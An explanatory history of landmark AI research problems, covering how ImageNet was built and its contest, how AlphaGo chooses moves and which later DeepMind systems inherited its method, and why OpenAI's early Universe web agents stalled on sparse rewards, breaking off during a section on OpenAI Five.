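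People had to check every candidate picture. Fei-Fei Li first planned to hire Princeton undergraduates, but she and her student Jia Deng calculated that the work would take more than 18 years. *Where have we been?*, their slides from 2017, shows a version of the calculation. With 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidates in each, three people checking every picture and two pictures checked per second, the work takes 600 million seconds, or about 19 years for one person working day and night. A hundred people working 40 hours a week could finish in about ten months, so the obstacle was finding and paying them. The team also considered letting algorithms do part of the checking, but decided against it because a dataset made that way could only be as good as the algorithms of its day.

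They solved the problem with Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where customers pay workers small sums for short tasks. Each worker saw the definition of a category and a set of candidate pictures, and marked the pictures that matched. Workers made mistakes and disagreed, particularly about narrow categories, so the team had several people label each picture.

How many people labelled a picture depended on the category. For each category, at least ten people voted on a sample of pictures, and the team used their votes to estimate how likely a picture was to belong in the category, given the votes it received. Two "yes" votes and no "no" votes made it 97% likely that a picture showed a cat, but only 83% likely that it showed a Burmese cat. The team then collected votes on each remaining picture until the estimate passed a set threshold. When other people checked 80 categories, 99.7% of the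 pictures were correct. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part between 2007 and 2010.

The version of ImageNet that Deng and colleagues described in 2009 had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. They hoped to reach about 50 million images within two years, but never did. By August 2014 the dataset had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Accounts that give 14 million images and nearly 22,000 categories for the 2009 release are using figures from the later dataset.

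### A poster and two weak contests

A few months into the project, a mentor told Li, "I think you've taken this idea way too far," and advised her to grow with her field rather than leap so far ahead of it. Li recalls this in her memoir, the main source for Understanding AI's history of the period, *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. The work strained her budget and her students' patience for more than two years. In 2009 the main computer-vision conference, CVPR, accepted the paper only as a poster, so the team had to stand beside a large printed summary and hope that people would stop. Li found this an anticlimax.

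To attract users, Li and her colleagues started the yearly ImageNet Challenge in 2010. Teams trained on about 1.2 million ImageNet images in 1,000 categories, and every team used the same test images. Eleven teams entered in the first year. The winners used hand-designed features and support vector machines, and Li thought the result was only slightly better than existing work. Only four teams entered in 2011, and the best result improved by 2.4 percentage points, again with hand-designed features. Li began to wonder whether the critics had been right and the dataset was too much for most algorithms.

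### What changed in 2012

The organisers measured progress by top-5 error. For each photograph, a program names five categories, and its answer counts as correct if one of them matches the label. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which all five guesses are wrong:

error = (1/*N*) Σᵢ minⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ

*N* is the number of test photographs, and *d*ᵢⱼ is 0 if guess *j* for photograph *i* is right and 1 if it is wrong. A program that picked five categories at random would have an error of 99.5%. The organisers allowed five guesses because each photograph had only one label. If a picture labelled "strawberry" also showed an apple, a program with one guess could be marked wrong for correctly naming the apple.

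In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet in the ImageNet contest. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. That entry combined seven networks, two of which had also been trained on the rest of ImageNet. With only the contest's training images, the team's error was 16.4%, still almost ten points below the runner-up's.

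The table, from figures given by Russakovsky and colleagues, shows the best entry each year among those that used only the contest's training images.

| Year | Teams | Lowest top-5 error | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 28.2% | Hand-designed features |
| 2011 | 4 | 25.8% | Hand-designed features |
| 2012 | 6 | 16.4% | Neural network (AlexNet) |
| 2013 | 24 | 11.7% | Neural network |
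| 2014 | 36 | 6.7% | Neural network |

The categories changed somewhat before 2012, so the first three rows are not perfectly comparable. But the best method without a neural network did slightly worse in 2012 than in 2011. The winning error fell to 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the organisers then ended the contest.

AlexNet was a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture. Yann LeCun had developed such networks about 20 years earlier to read handwritten digits. His 1998 network had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million parameters. Krizhevsky trained it for five or six days on two graphics chips made for video games. His team also used some newer techniques, including a simpler formula for each artificial neuron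 that made training several times faster.

Even ImageNet was barely large enough. Choosing one of 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels supply about 12 million bits, far too few to determine the network's 60 million parameters. To keep the network from memorising the photographs, the team also trained it on shifted and mirrored copies of them and switched off half the neurons in some layers at random during training. Without the altered copies, they would have had to use a much smaller network. This is good evidence for Li's view that data was a bottleneck. The largest earlier object-recognition datasets with clean labels had contained only tens of thousands of images, too few for a network like AlexNet to learn much from.

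### The dataset paper's citations

The 2009 paper drew little attention in its first two years. In their 2017 slides, Li and Deng gave Google Scholar citation counts of 4,386 and 2,847 for two ImageNet papers, the larger presumably for the 2009 one. In a 2025 interview with Li, transcribed by The Singju Post, the interviewer said ImageNet had over 80,000 citations.

If both figures are roughly right and refer to the same paper, it received about 550 citations a year until 2017 and more than 9,000 a year afterwards. About 95% of its citations came after the contest ended. The comparison is rough because the interviewer named no database and part of the increase reflects the growth of AI research. Still, a funder could have learned almost nothing about the project's eventual influence from its citations in 2011.

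### Good judgement or luck?

Li had not planned for neural networks or graphics chips. Deng and colleagues hoped people would use ImageNet for training, benchmarking and the study of human vision, but they mentioned no particular kind of algorithm. Li recalls that most people in her field saw the neural network as a "dusty artifact". In 2017 she and Deng listed the revival of neural networks under "Unexpected Outcomes".

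Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades without enough data or computing power to prove his case. In 2006 the chip maker Nvidia released CUDA, software that lets programmers use graphics chips for other calculations, but downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years. ImageNet, neural networks and CUDA depended on one another, but the people behind them had not planned it that way. If fast enough chips had not arrived until 2020, ImageNet might have had few users for a decade.

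The sceptics were mostly right about the algorithms of 2009. In the first contest, seven of the 11 teams had a top-5 error above 50%, and after 2011 the hand-designed methods stopped improving. Deng's experiment with 16 animals had shown that more data could help an existing method, but nothing in the first two contests suggested a breakthrough. One reader went further in a comment on Understanding AI's history, arguing that the conventional wisdom had been correct because the parts did not work until someone combined them.

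Even if existing algorithms could not use a million images, the dataset could still be a good idea, because later algorithms might use them. Li was betting that whichever method eventually won would need a lot of varied, well-labelled data. That bet was safer than it looked to people who judged the project by the methods they had. Her mentor's advice was sensible for a young professor's career, since she could easily have run out of money before anyone needed the result.

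Comparing ImageNet with similar projects partly guards against hindsight selection. Tiny Images had more pictures, but they were only 32 pixels wide and, by the ImageNet team's estimate, only 10 to 25% were correctly labelled. Players of an online game called ESP had labelled millions of pictures, but the public could get only about 60,000. The Lotus Hill dataset had detailed outlines of objects, but researchers had to buy it. ImageNet was large, accurate and free, and it came with a contest. So size alone was probably not enough, and some of ImageNet's success came from deliberate choices by Li's team. However, these descriptions of the rivals come from ImageNet's makers, who had a reason to stress the rivals' weaknesses.

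Li seems to have judged the direction well and been lucky with the timing, both in 2012 and earlier. She committed to the project before she had an affordable way to label the pictures, and she and Krishna call the launch of Mechanical Turk a "fortunate coincidence". By Hamming's standard, ImageNet became a good problem only when Mechanical Turk gave her a way to attack it, some months after she had started.

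### The "north star" account

Li and Krishna explain the project differently, arguing that a field makes progress when researchers find a "north star", a fundamental problem that can draw in many people and guide their work for years. Object recognition seemed to be one because people needed help searching and sorting their growing collections of digital photographs, and because recognition is central to human vision. People can tell a tiger from a lamb within 300 milliseconds, and particular regions of the brain respond to particular kinds of object. Li's team then turned the goal into three requirements for a dataset: scale, diversity and quality.

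The account helps explain why Li persisted through two disappointing contests, but not why she succeeded where others did not, because nearly everyone in her field had the same goal. The researchers who designed features by hand for PASCAL VOC also wanted machines to recognise objects. Li differed in what she thought was holding the work back, and a researcher who wants to learn from her should probably pay more attention to that diagnosis than to her goal.

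Li and Krishna suggest that a problem was probably fundamental if solving it makes neighbouring problems easier. Object recognition meets this test. Researchers found that a network trained on ImageNet could learn other visual tasks more easily, such as locating each object in a picture, and by 2022 almost every computer-vision method started from a network trained this way. This kind of reuse is called transfer learning, and the first round of training is called pretraining. The test is a good one, but nobody could have applied it in 2007, so it cannot show that Li's choice was well founded when she made it.

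### What the field neglected afterwards

Li had started ImageNet to shift attention from models to data, but its success sent many researchers back to algorithms. The contest's training set did not change after 2012, so teams that trained on those images alone could improve only by building better networks. In 2017, five years after AlexNet, Li and Deng noted that most researchers were still pretraining on the same one million or so images, although ImageNet had 15 million. They cited work by Chen Sun and colleagues, who had found that each tenfold increase in training data still improved performance by roughly the same amount.

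They also made little use of the hierarchy that Li had taken from WordNet. The organisers first tried a score that penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a container ship. They dropped it after finding that it ranked the entries in the same order as top-5 error. Dropping it was reasonable for choosing a winner, but it left teams with no reward for using the hierarchy.

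The labels also narrowed the problem, because each photograph had only one, which didn't describe how the things in it were related. Li and Deng's slides include a picture of a man on a scale while another person secretly presses a foot on it and others laugh. A program could label the people, the scale and the room correctly and still miss the joke. High scores could hide this gap. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a top-5 error of 4.94%, below the 5.1% that Russakovsky and colleagues had estimated for people, but cautioned that this did not mean machines saw better in general. Many of the human errors came from confusing similar categories, such as the contest's 120 breeds of dog, or from not knowing that a category was on the list.

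Labels for people caused a different kind of harm. The team had filtered out slurs, but Li and Krishna admit that they were not sensitive enough to labels that offend when misapplied, such as guesses about a person's religion or sexual orientation. Some categories were very hard to illustrate without stereotypes. Pictures for "Bahamian" mostly showed people in ceremonial dress, which most Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Workers who checked the pictures could make such biases worse. Flaws in a dataset that thousands of researchers use spread into their systems.

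Pretraining on ImageNet also had limits that its popularity made easy to overlook. ImageNet has no pictures of tumours, and Mechanical Turk workers cannot label medical scans, so researchers in medical imaging have relied more on methods that need few labels. Labelling ImageNet carefully had taken two years and tens of thousands of workers, but this turned out not to be essential for ordinary photographs. By 2022, networks trained on web images and their accompanying text, without that checking, performed as well as networks trained on ImageNet.

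## AlphaGo: what winning at Go did and did not show

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, tested its AI programs on games. One of these programs, AlphaGo, plays Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround more of the board than their opponent. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one.

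Ten years later, in *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2026), traced the protein program AlphaFold 2 and the theorem prover AlphaProof back to that match. If he is right, Go was an excellent choice of problem, because work on it led to important science. Checking his claim requires finding out which parts of AlphaGo the later systems used.

### Why DeepMind chose Go

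Programs had mastered noughts and crosses in 1952, checkers in 1994 and chess in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, but they still played Go like amateurs. Hurley's *Where does AlphaGo go now?* quotes the computer scientist Peter Drake, who in 2004 described Go as one of the grand problems of AI. Hassabis called Go "the pinnacle of game AI research", according to the World Economic Forum's *Man vs machine* (2016).

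Go is hard for a computer partly because of its size. A player has up to 361 choices for each move and a game can last 300 moves, which gives a rough upper limit of 361³⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁶⁷, sequences of moves. A program would have fewer to consider, because the choices shrink as the board fills and different sequences can reach the same position. But even the number of possible positions, about 10¹⁷⁰, is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. It is also hard to tell who is ahead in the middle of a game, because the winner is decided only at the end and a stone may turn out to be important a hundred moves after a player places it.

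Go was also practical to work on because its rules are simple, a computer can play it very fast, and the winner is clear. Hassabis has said that DeepMind started with games because they were an efficient way to develop and test AI, but that they were "never the end goal" (Rothman, 2023, in *Starting at Go*). By DeepMind's own account, then, Go was a proxy, and the goal was to develop learning methods that would work elsewhere. In *AlphaGo*, Hassabis (2016) hoped to extend these methods to climate modelling and the analysis of complex diseases.

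Silver and Hassabis write in *AlphaGo* (2016) that experts had predicted a computer would need at least another ten years to beat an elite professional. They don't name the experts, but few people seem to have expected a quick result. Lee recalls in *8 years later* (2024) that he thought he would win easily. The surprise explains much of the attention the match received, but it is poor evidence that the problem was important, because a ten-year forecast reflects how difficult a problem looks, not how useful a solution would be.

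### How AlphaGo chooses a move

AlphaGo uses two neural networks to make its search manageable. The policy network assigns a probability to each possible move in a position, so the program can concentrate on a few promising moves. The value network estimates who will win from a position, so the program doesn't have to play every line to the end.

DeepMind first trained the policy network on 30 million moves from games between human experts. It learned to predict the expert's move 57% of the time, compared with a previous record of 44%. To train the network to win rather than to predict experts, the team then had versions of it play thousands of games against one another, which is called self-play. David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, told Hurley that this training made the network more likely to play the kinds of moves played in won games and less likely to play those from lost games.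 Afterwards, the policy network could beat strong Go programs that built enormous search trees, without any search of its own. The value network also learned to estimate the winner from the self-play games.

In a match, AlphaGo combines the networks with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores possible continuations and keeps a running average of how well each one turns out. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who recently rebuilt AlphaGo, explains the steps in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*. The program starts from the current position and repeats the following cycle, probably tens of thousands of times per move in the match against Lee:

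1. It follows the most promising moves through the tree until it reaches a position that it has not yet explored.
2. It adds the possible next moves to the tree, with a probability for each from the policy network.
3. It estimates the chance of winning from there.
4. It updates the averages for every move on the path back to the start. A 0.6 chance for one player counts as 0.4 for the other.

The version that played Lee evaluated a position by combining the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game played from that position to the end. If the value network gave 0.6 and the quick game ended in a win, which counts as 1, an equal weighting would give 0.8.

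The program has to decide in the first step which move is "most promising". It picks the move with the highest score under this rule:

score = *Q* + *c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the average result so far of searches that included the move, and *P*, the prior, is the probability the policy network gives the move. *N* is the number of times the search has passed through the position, *n* is the number of times it has tried this move, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus for moves to which the policy network gives a high probability and which the search has seldom tried.

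Suppose that there are only two candidate moves, that *c* is 1 and that the search has passed through the position 100 times. It has tried move A 90 times, with an average result of 0.55 and a prior of 0.7. It has tried move B 10 times, with an average of 0.50 and a prior of 0.3. The scores are

A: 0.55 + 0.7 × 10 / 91 = 0.63

B: 0.50 + 0.3 × 10 / 11 = 0.77

The search therefore tries B, although A has done better so far, because it knows much less about B. Now suppose that the next five tries of B go badly and its average drops to 0.42. *N* is 105, and its square root is about 10.25:

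A: 0.55 + 0.7 × 10.25 / 91 = 0.63

B: 0.42 + 0.3 × 10.25 / 16 = 0.61

The search goes back to A. When it stops, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often, here A, with 90 visits against 15. The prior matters most at the beginning, when the search has produced few results, and those results count for more as the visits add up.

### The results

AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 499 of 500 games in a tournament against the strongest other Go programs. It also beat them after giving them four free moves. These programs played at amateur level, so the tournament showed a big improvement over earlier programs but not how AlphaGo would do against professionals. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in a private match, becoming the first program to beat a professional. Fan was ranked second dan, on a professional scale that goes up to nine, so the match against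 Lee was a stronger test.

Lee lost the first three games, won the fourth and lost the fifth. In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a mistake to the commentators, and AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. About a hundred moves later, the stone helped decide the game. If the 1 in 10,000 estimate was also the prior in the selection rule, the move's bonus would have been tiny, and good results in the search must have made up for it. Move 37 is therefore fair evidence that AlphaGo did more than imitate the experts whose games it had learned from.

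AlphaGo responded so badly to Lee's 78th move in the fourth game that Silver cancelled the next day's activities to look for a bug, but the team found none. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2022) later showed that a program can win nearly every game against ordinary opponents and still have blind spots that a specialised opponent can find. The match against Lee did settle whether a computer could beat one of the best players in the world, which was the question DeepMind had asked in public.

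### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo's first successor was a test of which parts of the original mattered. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a program that learned Go without human games, starting from random moves. DeepMind also removed a few hand-designed descriptions of the board and the quick simulated games played to the end, and merged the policy and value networks into one, but kept the tree search and self-play. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee.

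So the human games had been useful but not necessary, although training without them took a lot of computing. Jang says that AlphaGo Zero needed about 30 hours just to catch up with a network trained on human play. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, puts the training at about 3 × 10²³ calculations, far more than any other AI system of its time. KataGo, an open-source program from 2020, needed only about a fortieth of the computing to train a very strong player from scratch. Jang spent about $3,000 on his final training run, though unlike DeepMind, he could train against KataGo.

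DeepMind then applied all the main parts of AlphaGo Zero to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). The resulting system, AlphaZero, mastered chess within hours and beat Stockfish, then one of the best specialised chess programs. But DeepMind had to train a separate network for each game, and a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. The training method carried over between games, but the knowledge gained from playing one game did not. This was a significant gap for anyone who saw Go as a step towards general intelligence.

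### AlphaFold 2 as the test case

Hassabis's strongest example is AlphaFold 2, because predicting protein structures had been an open problem for more than 50 years and the work won him and John Jumper a Nobel Prize in 2024. In 2017, he and Silver had named protein folding as a problem to which "similar techniques" might apply. The comparison is natural because a protein's chain of amino acids could in theory fold in an astronomical number of ways, and the number of possible Go games is also astronomical.

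The first AlphaFold already took a different route. The review *Before and after AlphaFold2* describes how DeepMind trained a network on known structures to predict the distances between parts of the chain, then adjusted the chain in small steps until it fitted the predictions. In 2018 this system won CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Its median error was 6.6 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of a hydrogen atom), which was far too large to be useful to most biologists. DeepMind tried to improve the design for about six months, decided that it would never be accurate enough and started again. Hassabis recalls that for another six months to a year the new system was much worse than the old one.

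*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the result, AlphaFold 2. The network takes a protein's sequence together with similar sequences from other proteins, which are informative because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution. It refines its estimate of how the parts of the protein relate to one another, then directly outputs the position of each atom. At the 2020 contest, its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method.

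AlphaFold 2 doesn't choose moves, so it has no policy network, value network or tree search. DeepMind trained it on protein structures determined by experiment, and Jumper and colleagues write that this alone was enough for high accuracy. They then improved it by having a trained network predict the structures of about 350,000 more sequences, keeping the high-confidence predictions, and training a new network on these and the experimental structures.

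That last step is the closest thing to self-play in AlphaFold 2, since the system learns from its own output. But the rules of Go determine who won each of AlphaGo Zero's games, while nothing outside the network checked AlphaFold's extra predictions. That step also needed a good network to begin with, whereas AlphaGo Zero started with random moves.

Technically, AlphaFold 2 depended more on the kind of contribution ImageNet made than on the kind AlphaGo made. Several generations of biologists had built a public database of protein structures, and CASP provided a fair test. Rothman stresses how much AlphaFold depended on this investment. AlphaGo contributed in other ways. Hassabis says that DeepMind started the protein project "roughly the day we came back" from Seoul, and Jumper applied for a job after hearing rumours that DeepMind was moving from Go to proteins. Silver also co-wrote the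 AlphaFold 2 paper. Without AlphaGo, the project might well have started later, with less money and without Jumper. But Hassabis had put protein folding on his list of problems long before, and the method would probably have looked much the same.

### AlphaProof and the other descendants

Hassabis calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture, and its design supports that claim. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe a single network that suggests the next step of a proof and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search uses both outputs, with a selection rule of the same form as AlphaGo's. Each step subtracts one point, so a value of −7 is an estimate that seven steps remain. The search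 clearly helps, since AlphaProof's score on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad rose from 33.2% to 43.7% when Hubert and colleagues raised the computing time from 2 minutes to 12 hours per problem on one of Google's AI chips.

AlphaProof needed a supply of problems instead of self-play, because a proof has no opponent and mathematics has no single starting position. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, often making several versions of each. AlphaProof could practise even on a bad translation, by trying to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

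AlphaProof is also closer to the AlphaGo of 2016 than to AlphaGo Zero in its use of human knowledge. Its network first learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of code and mathematical text, and then from about 300,000 steps in proofs written by people.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and each solution took two to three days of computing. A separate system solved a geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Harmonic's system Aristotle, which also uses Monte Carlo tree search, reached gold-medal standard in 2025.

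The table sets out what each system shares with AlphaGo.

| System | Policy and value networks | Tree search | Self-play | Human examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Yes, separate | Yes | Yes | 30 million expert moves |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Yes, merged | Yes | Yes | None |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Yes, merged | Yes | Yes | None |
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | No | No | No | Experimental protein structures |
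| AlphaProof (2024) | Yes, merged | Yes | No, translated problems | Text, code and human proofs |

Hassabis names three more descendants of AlphaGo. Gemini Deep Think, a language model that also reached gold-medal standard in 2025, used "an approach inspired by AlphaGo". AlphaEvolve looks for better algorithms by exploring possible programs, and an "AI co-scientist" has software agents debate hypotheses. He doesn't specify which of AlphaGo's parts these systems contain. Searching through possibilities is an old idea in computing, so a system can do it without drawing much on AlphaGo. Direct descent from AlphaGo is therefore well established for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and AlphaProof, but unproven for these three. AlphaFold 2 is connected to AlphaGo through DeepMind's staff and ambitions, and hardly at all through its method.

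### What made Go tractable

AlphaGo's method depends on several features of Go that most real tasks lack. The rules are exact, so the program can list every legal move and compute the position that follows each one. This gives it a perfect simulator, in which it can try millions of moves without consequences. Every game also ends in a clear win or loss, which provides the labels for training the value network.

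A manager deciding whether to launch a product has no complete list of options and can't replay the market to see what would have happened otherwise, and a good year's sales may have had other causes. A program could still make predictions about such a decision, but it couldn't improve the way AlphaGo Zero improved at Go.

Mathematics written in Lean has all three features, which is probably why AlphaGo's method transferred so well. Hubert and colleagues compare proving a theorem to "a single-player game in a perfectly simulated environment". Lean supplies the rules and checks whether a proof is finished, but only for problems that somebody has already translated into Lean.

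Researchers have loosened some of the conditions. DeepMind's *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) presented MuZero, which keeps AlphaZero's search but learns its own model of how the game works. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in the board games and set records on a collection of Atari video games. It still had a score to aim for and unlimited practice. In the strategy game StarCraft, where a program can't easily look ahead through a tree of moves, DeepMind trained players against fixed opponents and used what they learned to teach the main player.

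### Why search is a good teacher

AlphaGo Zero's training gave it an advantage that language models mostly lack. In reinforcement learning for language models, the model usually writes a complete answer, which can run to more than 100,000 tokens, and a checker marks it right or wrong. Training then makes everything in the correct answers more likely, including the parts that didn't help.

Jang uses an example from Go to show how little wins and losses alone teach. Two almost identical players play 100 games of 300 moves each, and one of them wins 51. If the extra win came from a single better move, then one of the 30,000 moves is worth learning from, and the results don't show which. A 51–49 score could also be pure luck.

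Tree search avoids most of this problem by giving the network a better answer for every move. In the earlier example, the policy network gave A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. The search then visited A 90 times and B 15 times, or 86% and 14% of the visits. Training moves the network towards those figures, so the next search starts closer to what this one found and can improve on it. This also works for moves in lost games, since the search suggests what the loser should have played.

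Jang's comparison applies more to AlphaGo Zero and later systems than to the AlphaGo that beat Lee. That earlier version's self-play rewarded moves from won games, much as language model training rewards correct answers. Jang also warns that search does not always improve on the network. For example, if the players always resign early, the network may lose its ability to evaluate the end of a game, and the search will then spread the network's mistakes to earlier moves.

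He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the "jury is still out" on whether tree search will work for language models. The selection rule counts how often the search has tried each move, but a language model will hardly ever write the same line of reasoning twice, so the counts mean little. It is also hard to estimate the value of an unfinished argument. AlphaProof gets around the first difficulty by sampling a limited number of steps and merging those that lead to the same state. This works because Lean defines the state exactly, which ordinary language does not.

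Language models have nonetheless improved a great deal with the noisier method, as Hubert and colleagues acknowledge, citing OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. A clean signal is therefore an advantage, but enough computing can make up for its absence as long as the model sometimes succeeds. In Go, one player wins even when both move at random, so a program can learn from its very first game. A language model that produced random words would almost never answer a question correctly, so it would have nothing to learn from.

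### The question Go left open

DeepMind's choice of Go looks excellent if the question was whether neural networks could replace both exhaustive search and human expertise in a setting with known rules. They could, and others could reuse the method. Go also does well by the test Li and Krishna proposed for object recognition, which is whether solving a problem makes related problems easier, because solving it helped with chess, shogi and formal proof.

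AlphaGo showed much less about how a program could become competent at many tasks in a world without a rulebook. AlphaZero was trained from scratch for each game, and work on Go could not show what a system needs to know before trial and error becomes useful, because in Go it needs to know only the rules. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has called the field's focus on games a misstep, and Yao argues that pretraining supplied the missing knowledge. Both criticisms are reasons not to read AlphaGo's success as a sign that games were the way to reach general intelligence, though neither makes it a bad project.

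Playing Go also didn't require AlphaGo to choose what to work on. Hassabis writes that true invention would mean creating a game as deep as Go, which is harder than finding a new strategy in it. Hubert and colleagues likewise describe mathematical taste as an open problem. AlphaProof's training system ranks problems by "interestingness", but it rates a problem highly if AlphaProof has rarely or never tried it, or has solved it in only some recent attempts. This is a sensible way to pick exercises, but it doesn't measure whether a problem is worth solving.

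## OpenAI's early agents: a question asked too soon

DeepMind tested its learning methods on video games before it turned to Go. For about six years afterwards, many AI researchers hoped that games would lead to general agents, programs that perceive a situation, choose actions and learn from the results. OpenAI, which started in late 2015, tried to extend this idea to ordinary computer use, with agents learning by trial and error, but the attempt failed. AI agents now do a great deal of work on computers, but researchers built them in a different way, and the people involved still disagree about what was wrong with the first approach.

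### Learning Atari games from the screen

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described a DeepMind program that learned to play games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. It received the screen images, the changes in score and a list of possible joystick actions, but no rules. Its neural network estimated *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward a player can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s* and playing as well as possible from then on. If the next situation is certain, correct estimates satisfy

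*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r* + *γ* · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there. The number *γ*, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If an action earns 1 point, the best next action is worth 5, and *γ* is 0.9, the estimate should be 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. Training repeatedly moves the network's estimates towards these targets, so credit for a reward gradually passes back to the actions that led to it.

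Learning can't start without a reward. At first the program chose all its actions at random, and over the first million frames the share of random actions fell to one in ten. In Pong, random play wins a point now and then, which gives the program a reward to learn from.

Mnih and colleagues used the same network design and settings for seven games. The program beat all earlier methods on six of them and a human expert on three. But according to *Learning to Play*, a network trained on one game could not play another well, as was later the case with AlphaZero.

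### Turning the computer into a game

In April 2016 OpenAI released Gym, a toolkit meant to give reinforcement learning the benchmarks it needed (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, *OpenAI Gym*, 2016). Every task has the same interface. The agent sends an action and gets back an observation and a reward, so a researcher can try one agent on many tasks without rewriting it. A website displayed users' results on public scoreboards.

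Eight months later, OpenAI released a much more ambitious platform, described in *Universe* (2016). Universe ran a program on a remote desktop, where the agent saw the pixels and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse. In principle, this turned any program into a Gym task without access to its code. OpenAI wanted to train a single agent on so many tasks that it could quickly master unfamiliar ones, which the company thought would be a major step towards general intelligence.

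The first release of Universe had about 1,000 tasks, mostly small browser games. Agents need a reward, so OpenAI built software that read the score off the screen, but only 100 of the 1,000 browser games had a working reward at launch. Universe also included Mini World of Bits, a set of 80 small web tasks, from clicking a particular button to answering a message in a simulated email program. For a more realistic test, OpenAI began building a task where the agent had to search for a flight on a recorded copy of a booking site. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) extended this work to a platform where agents complete tasks on the internet with low-level keyboard and mouse actions.

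The plan made sense because people do much of their work through a screen, and a learning method that could handle any screen would not need a new design for each job. In *Issue 19* of the newsletter *Import AI*, Clark (2016) saw the time he and his OpenAI colleagues had spent on Universe as a sign that competition in AI was moving from static datasets to environments and computing power. OpenAI hoped that researchers would make progress on Universe as quickly as they had on ImageNet.

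### Why the web agents could not get started

Some of Universe worked right away. OpenAI's starter agent learned Pong through the remote desktop in about an hour and scored +17 on a scale from −21 to 21, while people playing the same sped-up version scored −11. Agents also learned several racing games. These games reward the player often, whereas web tasks usually give a reward only when the task is complete.

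Suppose that a web task needs ten correct actions in a row, and that a random click or keystroke has a 1 in 100 chance of being right at each step. The chance that random trial completes the task is

(1/100)¹⁰ = 1/10²⁰

An agent would succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts. At a million attempts per second, it would take about three million years to earn its first reward. Until then every attempt earns zero, so the agent can't tell an attempt that got nine steps right from one that got none. Researchers call this the sparse reward problem.

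Either of two changes would make the task manageable. If the agent received a reward for each correct step, it could learn the steps one at a time, in about 100 tries each, or 1,000 in all. If it already got each step right half the time, it would finish the task on average once in 1,024 (2¹⁰) attempts, even without intermediate rewards. Real web tasks are easier than the example, because a user can often correct a mistake or fill in a form in any order. But the chance of success still falls with every extra step, so an agent could learn to click a button but not to book a flight.

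Results on the small web tasks fit this account. OpenAI reported at launch that some browser tasks were too hard for its agents to explore by trial and error, but that agents could solve them by imitating recorded human demonstrations. In *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (2018), Liu, Guu and colleagues wrote that learning "stagnates" when an agent cannot find a successful sequence of actions, and that a single mistake can ruin the whole sequence.

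Researchers did find ways around the problem within the benchmark. *Learning to Navigate the Web*, a 2019 conference paper, describes an agent that practised on smaller instructions the researchers generated for it. It reached 100% success on several difficult tasks without human demonstrations. But the method depended on someone arranging a suitable series of exercises, which a real flight-booking site doesn't provide. In *The Second Half*, Yao writes that OpenAI never came close to solving computer use or web navigation in this period.

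### Why the same approach worked for Dota 2

OpenAI had much more success with Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five players control "heroes" and try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which trained from June 2018 to April 2019. Training took about 770 petaflop/s-days, or 6.7 × 10²² calculations, a little over a fifth of Patel's estimate for AlphaGo Zero. The program learned by playing mostly against itself, processing a batch of about 2 million frames every two seconds.

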